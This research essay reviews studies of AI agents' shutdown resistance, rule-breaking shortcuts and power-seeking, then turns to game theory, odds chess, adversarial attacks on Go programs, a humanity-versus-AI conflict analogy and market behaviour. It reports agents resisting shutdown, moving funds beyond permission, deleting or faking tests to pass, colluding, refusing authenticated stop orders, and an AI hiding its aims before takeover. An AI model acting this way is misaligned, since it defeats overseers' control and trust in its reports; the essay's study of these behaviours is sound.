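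An agent that values survival only as a means to complete its task should stop resisting shutdown once the task is done, while one that values survival for its own sake should keep resisting. The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance began in 2025, when Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had models solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. The paper questions how much this shows, because the task involved no significant harm and most of the remaining results could count as evidence against widespread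 resistance.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told it that the shutdown order took precedence over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 attempts. If the true rate of resistance with that instruction were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 attempts would be only 5 per cent (0.997^1000), so the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Gemini also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

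Palisade's researchers found that some models resisted shutdown despite clear instructions. But one researcher agreed with Nanda that the models resisted largely to complete their task, and said Palisade had never claimed that they wanted survival for its own sake.

This agreement is consistent with Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot would resist shutdown because it can't win at chess if it is switched off. But an agent that was only trying to obey two conflicting orders would behave the same way. The two sides disagree about how well clear instructions can constrain a model. Nanda argues that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can tell it which limits come before the task. A critic replied that so many forbidden things are useful for so many tasks that developers can't list them all in advance.

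Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested for instrumental reasons more directly, by changing one feature of a job at a time. Each version had 210 runs.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |

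Agents took the shortcut more often when the permitted route was blocked, by 15.7 percentage points. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it far more often if it helped with the job. An agent copying a pattern from its training text would have been less likely to make that distinction. In these jobs, the rate depended on what the shortcut could achieve, and telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

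Records of the agents' actions show that in 83 of the 86 cases the agent was clearly using the shortcut for its task, and in 74 of those it tried the permitted route first. In 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limit. When the budget job had no permitted solution, one model, GLM-5.1, moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

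In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, clear rules made them take the shortcut much less often but did not stop it entirely. They took it in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

Agents in the Hugging Face incident also took their most extreme steps when they were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

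All this is good evidence that agents sometimes break limits because it helps with their current task. There is much less evidence that they gather power for whatever they might want later. In the SysAdmin study, where extra power was never necessary, agents rarely took any. Threatening to terminate a model for poor results didn't make this more common. The average rate was 1 per cent with the threat and 2 per cent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair jobs it had failed, and it openly gave its reason.

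### Does it grow with capability?

A model can avoid trouble because it is well behaved or because it isn't capable of much. In the SysAdmin study, Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero, but it usually gave up on difficult jobs after four or five turns. OpenAI reported that earlier models in the training contest stopped trying to publish their results when they reached the restrictions that the newer model got past.

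Working for longer can by itself make an agent more likely to cross a limit. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of crossing a limit in each hour of work, it will cross at least one in about 63 per cent of hundred-hour sessions (1 − 0.99^100). Azarm and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agents seeking power in 1.0 per cent of the tasks they finished within 5 turns and in 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. Harder tasks also take more turns, so length may not be the only cause.

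Comparisons between models show no clear trend with capability. The three most capable models resisted most in the shutdown experiments, but two of the strongest models in *Instrumental Choices* never took a shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro took one about equally often, in 17.3 and 16.7 per cent of runs. In AISI's incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models never did. These models differ in safety training as well as ability, so it's hard to tell which explains the differences in their behaviour.

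One way around this problem is to follow a single model through its training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 written scenarios, which invited behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. Another language model judged the responses. RLVR is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

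The model gave answers of the kind Omohundro would predict in 25.0 per cent of scenarios after it had learned from example answers. The rate rose to 38.2 per cent after training on preferred answers and to 46.1 per cent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final version. A larger model from the same family had a higher rate than the smaller one at both the first and final stages, but its rate also fell between them, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

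Two judges agreed on only 68.75 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. The scenarios also tested only what a model wrote. A model could learn to stop describing such plans without becoming less likely to carry them out.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because extra resources don't help a model solve a maths problem. OpenAI saw the opposite in a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common, and the training reinforced them. If both accounts are right, a forecaster needs to know what a system's training rewarded as well as how capable it is.

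### Scoring Omohundro's list

| Omohundro's forecast | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improve themselves | They improve AI systems when people ask | Undecided |
| They become rational | More consistent preferences, but erratic errors on long tasks | Partly right |
| They keep their goals | Some refused orders to stop, and others took up new goals | Mixed |
| They avoid counterfeit utility | Some faked the results of tests | Depends on the goal |
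| They protect themselves | Some resisted shutdown, mainly to finish a task | Partly right |
| They gather resources | A minority did, mainly when it helped with a task | Right in direction |

The evidence on whether agents protect their goals is hard to interpret. Azarm and colleagues sent agents an emergency order to abandon their work, with a code that proved it was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these orders and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, both on the stated grounds that they couldn't trust the message. The researchers scored these refusals separately from power-seeking, since refusing could reflect either an attempt to protect the goal or the caution of a careful employee who suspects fraud. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents adopted one another's goals quite easily. One had doubts about attacking a real company, but went ahead after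 another agent gave it permission that neither had the authority to give.

Omohundro's prediction that agents will avoid counterfeit utility is similarly hard to test, because the result depends on what the agent wanted. When GPT-5.2 couldn't get a server working, it deleted the test. GPT-5 Mini, unable to build a database program, wrote a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the test. These cases contradict Omohundro if the models wanted working software, but not if they wanted to pass the test. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the correct answers but kept going for days, because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them.

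Omohundro's forecast was about systems built without special precautions, but developers take precautions. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the security test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. Low rates are therefore compatible with the forecast, but the forecast is also hard to refute, because someone can credit any low rate to the precautions.

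A forecaster who expected agents never to take a shortcut would have been right in about 95 per cent of the runs in *Instrumental Choices*. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect the exceptions where the shortcut is useful. A forecaster who gave every run a 5 per cent chance of a shortcut would have been well calibrated overall, but that estimate would have been far too low for the runs where the permitted route was blocked and ten times too high for those where the shortcut was useless.

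## What a weaker player can count on against a stronger one

Whether an AI agent takes a shortcut depends on its goals, training and obstacles, and a forecaster may know little about any of these. In some games, though, a weaker player can limit how well an opponent does without knowing anything about that opponent. The guaranteed value of a game is the result a player can secure whatever the opponent does. In noughts and crosses it is a draw, so an adult who knows the game can count on at least a draw against any machine that follows the rules.

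### Guaranteed value

Suppose two players each choose in secret, and then one pays the other. The table shows how much the row player wins, with a minus sign where the row player pays.

| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks top | 3 | −1 |
| Row player picks bottom | −2 | 2 |

If the row player always picks top, a sensible opponent will always pick right and collect 1 each round. Always picking bottom is worse, because the opponent will pick left and collect 2. The row player does better by tossing a fair coin to choose the row. The row player's average is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 when the opponent picks left, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 when the opponent picks right. Even a far cleverer opponent who knows about the coin loses an average of 0.5 per round with either column.

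The opponent has a guarantee too. By picking left at random three times in eight, it holds the row player to an average of 0.5 from either row. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that the two guarantees always match in a game with two players, a finite number of options and exactly opposed interests. If p stands for the row player's probabilities, q for the opponent's, and V(p, q) for the row player's average winnings, then

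max over p of [min over q of V(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of V(p, q)].

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest average the opponent can hold them to. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem.

To use it, the row player has to know the rules. If the row player had overlooked a third column in which both rows lose 5, the coin would guarantee only −5. The row player must also keep the coin flip private until both players have chosen. An opponent who could see it would pick right against top and left against bottom, and the row player would lose 1.5 a round on average.

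The row player can count on an average of 0.5 even if the opponent has other aims, but 0.5 is a good forecast of the result only when their interests are opposed. For example, two friends who want to meet, and who each toss a coin to choose between two cafés, have a half chance of meeting, but they could make it certain with a phone call. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so against an opponent who always picks left, the row player still has about a 2 per cent chance of being behind after 100 rounds.

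Chess players see every move, so they don't need to randomize their own. Either one side can force a win from the start or both can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which is true, because the game is too big to calculate, so a weaker player can't use the strategy that would guarantee that result. Poker programs that have beaten professionals only approximate the equivalent strategy for poker.

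### Learning the better option

A player who faces the same choice many times can get a guarantee without knowing the payoffs in advance. Suppose there are N options and T rounds, each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the player sees all the losses after each round. Under a standard rule, the player starts by giving every option a weight of 1 and picks at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, the player multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how fast the player learns.

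Regret is the player's expected total loss, L, minus the total loss of the single option that turned out best, L*. The proof follows the sum of the weights. That sum can't fall below the best option's own weight, e^(−ηL*), but it shrinks whenever the player expects to lose. Comparing the two gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right side equal to √(T ln N / 2). With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, each term is about 17, and the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. Even an opponent that knows the rule and chooses the losses can't push regret above this limit, as long as it can't see each random pick beforehand.

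A player who used this rule in the row-and-column game without knowing the payoffs would come close to the guaranteed value. The payoffs span 5 units, so regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 5 × √(1,000 × ln 2 / 2), which is about 93, or 0.093 per round. The row that does better in hindsight always averages at least 0.5, so the player can expect to average at least 0.41.

However, regret is calculated with the opponent's choices held fixed, so it leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Suppose two neighbours can each help or shirk every week. If both help, each loses 0.25, and if both shirk, each loses 0.75. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the shirker loses nothing. One neighbour helps in the first week and then copies what the other did the week before.

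Someone who shirks for 1,000 weeks loses about 749 in total but has zero regret, because they would have lost more by helping in any given week, given what the neighbour did. Someone who always helped would have lost only 250, because the neighbour would have kept helping too. Sellers who react to each other's prices face the same problem, so low regret is a much better sign of good play against the weather, which doesn't react, than against a rival who does.

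### Calibration against an adversary

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a similar guarantee for forecasters in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Suppose an adversary controls the weather and wants the forecasts to be wrong. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out each day's forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and keep it dry otherwise.

A forecaster who picks at random between nearby probabilities can avoid this, because the adversary can't tell which one they will pick. Over a long enough run, it will rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and the same holds for every other forecast made often. Sergiu Hart showed that this follows from the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew the adversary's chance of rain each day, announcing it would keep the forecasts calibrated, so there must be a random method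 that does almost as well without knowing it.

The method requires no understanding of the weather. A forecaster who uses it may know no more than the weather service that always gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, so calibration alone is little evidence of how much a forecaster knows.

### Chess with missing pieces

A guaranteed value is the same however well the opponent plays, but the actual result of a game often depends on mistakes. Chess players can study this by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

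In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3549, in games where Stockfish started without some of its pieces. titotal was rated about 1100, so the Elo formula gives roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning on equal terms. With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops missing, each side won twice. With a rook missing, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win. With a knight missing, titotal lost every game.

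titotal's plan was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, titotal started the queen games with 39 points against 30, a 30 per cent advantage. After trading off all the knights and bishops, it would be 27 against 18, or 50 per cent, with fewer pieces left to set traps. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game.

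An advantage is worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. Its developers had built it for games with equal forces, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. In a lost endgame, where a grandmaster would set traps, it may move its king to a far corner to delay checkmate by a few moves, which makes the win easier for a beginner.

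### Programs that expect mistakes

Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built versions for playing at odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the volunteers trained the program's neural network on games that it started a knight down against a program that imitates strong human play. Leela then played 18 games a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 such games against grandmasters and drawn eight.

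A stricter test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with prize money and 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a rating of 2321. In the 17 games against titled players, its performance rating was 2417.

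The organisers estimate from these and other games that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if given an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 if given an extra knight. The knight estimate depends mostly on games played elsewhere, since only two of the Jerusalem games were at those odds. Many of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings.

Leela did better against stronger opponents because they played on, and often lost, where weaker players took early draws. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) explains that the odds programs play for the best chance of a win or draw against a person of the level the handicap implies. A program with an expected score of one half will accept an early draw when it is far behind.

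To see why expecting mistakes helps, suppose a program is a rook down and has two possible moves. After the solid move, a good human player will go on to win 95 per cent of the time. The risky move gives up another pawn and loses faster if the human finds one difficult reply, but 30 per cent of the time the human will miss it and fail to win. A program that assumes perfect replies rates both positions as lost and has no reason to take the risk, while one that models human mistakes takes it because it raises the chance of avoiding a loss from 5 to 30 per cent. The grandmaster Sadler likewise writes that at odds, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves.

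More calculation can even make the first kind of program worse. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested two search methods, each playing without a queen against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As a standard search goes deeper, it gives increasing weight to the opponent's best reply, so it abandons a trap once it finds the opponent's escape. Joshi's version stops revising its estimate of the opponent's replies after examining them a few times. If this brief search suggests that the opponent will err 70 per cent of the time, the program keeps that figure and continues to improve only its own moves. The change added about 150 rating points against people online. But a program that assumes too weak an opponent will choose moves that a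 competent one can punish.

### When a won position isn't a win

In theory, a master with an extra rook should win, but in Jerusalem the person with the rook failed to win 26 of 31 games. A position's theoretical value is the result that perfect players would reach. To forecast a real game, a forecaster also needs to know how often the player who is ahead makes mistakes and how good the opponent is at causing them.

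Even a small error rate matters in a long game. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. People who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average. Several grandmasters tried for a prize, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, finished with a winning score, 20 to 14.

That challenge gave players only three minutes each, plus at most a second a move, and people play much better with more time to think. Playing without one rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match to Leela 9.5 to 4.5 despite starting with an extra rook, and another 14 to 2 with an extra knight.

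titotal's result was therefore partly a fact about Stockfish. The Leela team now thinks a person needs to be almost an international master to break even in fast games with an extra queen. But the broader claim, that a large enough handicap can defeat any skill, still holds. Amateurs can beat Leela when it gives up enough pieces, and the right forecast depends on how many pieces that is for a particular player.

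### Beating a champion with a bad strategy

A weaker player may also win by finding a flaw in a stronger one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

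In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

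One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The Elo formula can't describe these results with one rating per player, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst case falls below the value the player could have guaranteed. In the row-and-column game, always picking top can lose 1 a round, while flipping a coin to choose guarantees an average of 0.5, so always picking top has an exploitability of 1.5. Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability, because Go has around 10^172 positions, but an adversary that beats KataGo gives a lower bound on it.

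KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions, and the original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence on a newer version of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. The table shows how often a new adversary won when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move.

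| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions that people chose | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. A human beginner who learns about the ring trick can also recognise it in a slightly different shape, but the programs often could not. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the training method, in which a program plays mostly against itself and seldom faces an opponent that plays differently. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

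In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one without using the ring trick. He started with a handicap of two extra stones, which Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts at a lead of 18.5 points in the deciding game. People had already beaten KataGo with the ring trick, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first person to defeat it.

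After a heavy loss in the first game, Shin chose an opening in the second that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he won by 4.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that he again avoided fights and played for territory in the third game, winning by 11.5. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo has had little training in exploiting weaker opponents, so a program built for that, as Leela's odds versions are, might have done better.

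### Strong players with visible flaws

A program that nearly always wins can still make mistakes that a person can see. Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the human record, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position that it misjudges. White has extra pieces but no way through a wall of pawns. A person can easily tell that the position is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search nears the point where the rules end the game.

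Such positions are rare, so they hurt Stockfish's results in very few games. Its developers accept a change only after it passes a series of test games, and one reader explained that code to recognise these positions had not added enough strength to justify the complexity. A winning record therefore doesn't show that an engine is instrumentally efficient, which would mean that a person could never find a better move.

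A program with a flaw that appears in one game in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of playing a thousand games without revealing it. An opponent who knows about the flaw may be able to trigger it in nearly every game. A forecaster can use the program's record to predict results against opponents like those it has already played, but should be much less confident about an opponent who has had time to study a copy of the program.

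### From chess to open conflict

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared a fight between humanity and a much more capable AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. The amateur can win with an extra queen, titotal argued, and people might start with a far bigger advantage than that. If they discovered a hostile AI early, it could face the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers.

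Some lessons from odds games probably apply to a conflict between people and a more capable AI. The side with more resources still needs the skill to use them, and it does better when it can keep things simple and take its time. The more capable side benefits from confusion, hurry and a good model of its opponent's mistakes. An AI's visible flaws don't make it safe to fight. The Stockfish article argues that an AI could fail at tasks people find easy and still defeat them.

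Chess leaves out much that would help the more capable side. A chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, invent new ones or move in secret, and a fast thinker has to wait for a slow one. Both players also know the game has begun. One of titotal's readers objected that a capable AI would hide its aims until it had secured victory, so people might never get to use their early advantage. Another pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often get extra resources, and good human players still beat them.

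Other differences between chess and war help the weaker side. Chess has no luck or hidden information, but in a war, an AI might not be able to find a hidden submarine by reasoning, however intelligent it was. People could also change the rules, bring in other AI systems, or offer a deal, since both sides may prefer a settlement to a war. But neither side can calculate a guaranteed value, because nobody can list every option in an open conflict.

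Practice may matter as much as any of these. Leela's odds programs had played over a million games by December 2025, most of them with a queen missing, and their developers could adjust them after each defeat. An AI couldn't rehearse a war against humanity this way, though it might learn a lot about people from text and from working with them. Its developers could run copies of it thousands of times to look for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, but that would help them only if the copies behaved in tests as the AI would in a real conflict.

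## Prices and profits in markets with more capable traders

Buyers and sellers face limits that don't depend on skill. Nobody can spend money they don't have, and every sale needs a buyer. Some market patterns follow mostly from these limits, so a forecaster can predict them without knowing how clever the traders are.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen to demand if shoppers chose at random. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) works through an example. A shopper has 100 to spend on two goods and is equally likely to pick any combination that uses up the money. When the first good costs 1, the shopper buys between 0 and 100 units of it, or 50 on average. When it costs 2, the shopper can buy at most 50, and the average falls to 25.

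Individual shoppers stay unpredictable, and one in four will buy more at the higher price by chance. Four of the 14 simulated shoppers that Peck lists did so, but shoppers in the whole sample bought an average of 42.6 units at a price of 1 and 22.7 at a price of 2.

In *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, Peck (2006) shows that the choices needn't be equally likely. Any pattern of random choice gives the same result, as long as the average share of income that shoppers spend on the good doesn't change with its price. That condition can fail if a higher price convinces shoppers that the good is better. For example, shoppers with an income of 100 might spend an average of 10 on wine when a bottle costs 1, and 30 when it costs 2, so they would buy 15 bottles instead of 10. But if they already spent an average of 50 at the lower price, they couldn't buy more at the higher one, because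 their whole income would buy only 50 bottles.

According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker's shoppers still take prices as given. A stricter test would let traders who act at random set the prices.

### Random bids

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction. In this system, used by most stock exchanges, buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when the prices meet. The programs could not pay more than a good was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them. With only that limit, they captured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

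For example, say a seller has a ticket that cost 2, which Ann values at 10 and Bob at 6. Selling to Ann creates a gain of 8 and selling to Bob a gain of 4, whatever the price, because the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller. Suppose each buyer bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the seller takes the higher bid but asks for new bids if both are below 2. Ann wins five times in seven, because she can bid above 6 and Bob can't. The average gain is about 6.9, or 86 per cent of the maximum. If another seller's ticket cost 14, it would rightly stay unsold, because neither buyer values it that highly.

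Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the limit isn't part of the market. An exchange can stop people from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop Ann from paying more than a ticket is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. Refusing to trade at a loss is a limited form of rationality, and Gode and Sunder had built it into every program.

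Prices also never settled in these markets. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the random traders' prices typically had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. The figure was 1.74 for programs that learned from which earlier offers had succeeded, so a little learning was enough to make prices about as stable as they were with human traders.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can miss the equilibrium price by a wide and predictable margin when supply and demand have different shapes. The equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. If many sellers with a cost of 2 face a few buyers who value the good at 10, competition should push the price down to about 2, but random trades will take place anywhere between 2 and 10. Forecasting that traders will capture most of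 the gains from trade therefore requires weaker assumptions than forecasting the price.

### Language models as traders

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested whether cleverer traders do better than random ones. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models from early 2026. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. The equilibrium was six trades at $2, with total gains of $7.50. The researchers ran each five-round market ten times per model. The table shows the last round.

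| Traders | Trades | Price spread around $2 | Gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| People (Smith's experiment) | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |

GPT-5.4 did badly because its traders usually improved on the last offer by one cent and waited for the gap to close, so rounds ended before some profitable deals were made. In the fourth round they captured only 36 per cent of the possible gains, or $2.70. Longer rounds might have helped, and the study wasn't set up to compare large models with small ones. Still, a forecaster who expected the most capable traders to produce the most efficient market would have been wrong.

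*Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that a market of smart simulated traders became more efficient only when trading was restricted. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a simulated asset market.

### Profits that somebody else would have taken

When prices swing as widely as they do among random traders, a capable trader can buy cheaply and resell at a profit. Economists forecast that such trades will narrow price gaps until no profit is left, a condition called no-arbitrage. Suppose a sack of coffee costs 100 in one port and 115 in another, and shipping costs 8. A trader can earn 7 a sack by buying in the first port and selling in the second. The purchases raise the first price and the sales lower the second, until the gap is no more than 8.

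This forecast limits the gap between the prices but doesn't show whether coffee will cost 100 or 300. It needs only one alert trader with enough money, and it becomes more precise as traders become more capable. If a better-run firm can ship for 5, the gap should fall to 5. The forecast fails where something blocks the trade. For example, houses can stay overpriced even when many people can see it, because nobody can borrow a particular house, sell it and buy it back later for less. Underpricing disappears faster than overpricing because anyone can buy a bargain.

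The efficient-market hypothesis applies the same reasoning to prices at different times. If traders knew that a share priced at 50 would cost 60 tomorrow, they would buy it today and drive the price up. A forecaster can't predict the average change in an efficient price, apart from the normal reward for waiting and taking risk. The price may still jump, but the possible rises and falls have to average out, as they do in a better-informed agent's estimates.

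Whether a price is efficient depends on the forecaster. A drug company's share price may be efficient relative to an amateur but not relative to an employee who has seen unpublished trial results. When more capable traders enter a market, the amateur's position hardly changes because they already couldn't beat the price, but professionals who used to beat it have more to lose.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to gather. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so people would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect the information. In a simplified example, research on a company costs 2,000 and lets a trader buy 1,000 shares before the price corrects. The research is profitable only if the price is wrong by more than 2 per share, so smaller errors remain. If AI cuts the cost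 to 100, traders will remove errors larger than 0.10 per share. Prices become more accurate, but some error always remains, because without it the research would lose money.

The same reasoning suggests that a capable trader's profits depend on how many rivals can do what it does. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had a language model compete with four older learning algorithms to sell an identical product. The language model earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. But when another version of the language model faced an algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned, the algorithm took 71 per cent.

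### When the rules change

A shop sells 100 coats in each of 50 ordinary weeks and 1,500 in each of two half-price weeks, or 8,000 a year. The owner notices that halving the price multiplies sales by 15, decides to make the sale permanent, and expects to sell 78,000 a year. But many customers had been waiting for the sale. Once coats are always half price, they have no reason to wait, and the town doesn't need ten times as many coats.

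In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised economic policy models, arguing that people adjust their behaviour to the rules they expect, so a pattern observed under one set of rules may disappear under another. The usual remedy is to base the forecast on things the new rules don't change, such as what people want and what they can afford. If a shop makes its coat sale permanent, for example, its customers still have the same need for coats and the same incomes. Becker's result depends on what people can afford. If a tax raises the price of a good from 1 to 2, a shopper with 100 can buy at most 50 units, even if no such tax has existed before.

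### Too many equilibria

Economists often forecast a price by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour. For example, if two petrol stations sell the same fuel, compete for a single day, and drivers always choose the cheaper one, each station has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. This method works poorly when a market has many equilibria.

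Now suppose they compete every day. At the most profitable price they earn 5 each per day, 10 in total. A station that cuts its price slightly can take nearly all 10 today, but the other then charges cost price for ever, and both earn nothing from then on. If a station values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the high price is worth 5 / (1 − δ), which is at least 10 whenever δ is 0.5 or more. This threshold is the same if the total daily profit is 4 or 1. Sellers this patient can therefore sustain any price between cost and the monopoly level, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will reach.

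In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Some economists think some results like these arise because the programs explored too little. But Lee also describes evidence from a real market. In a study of German petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

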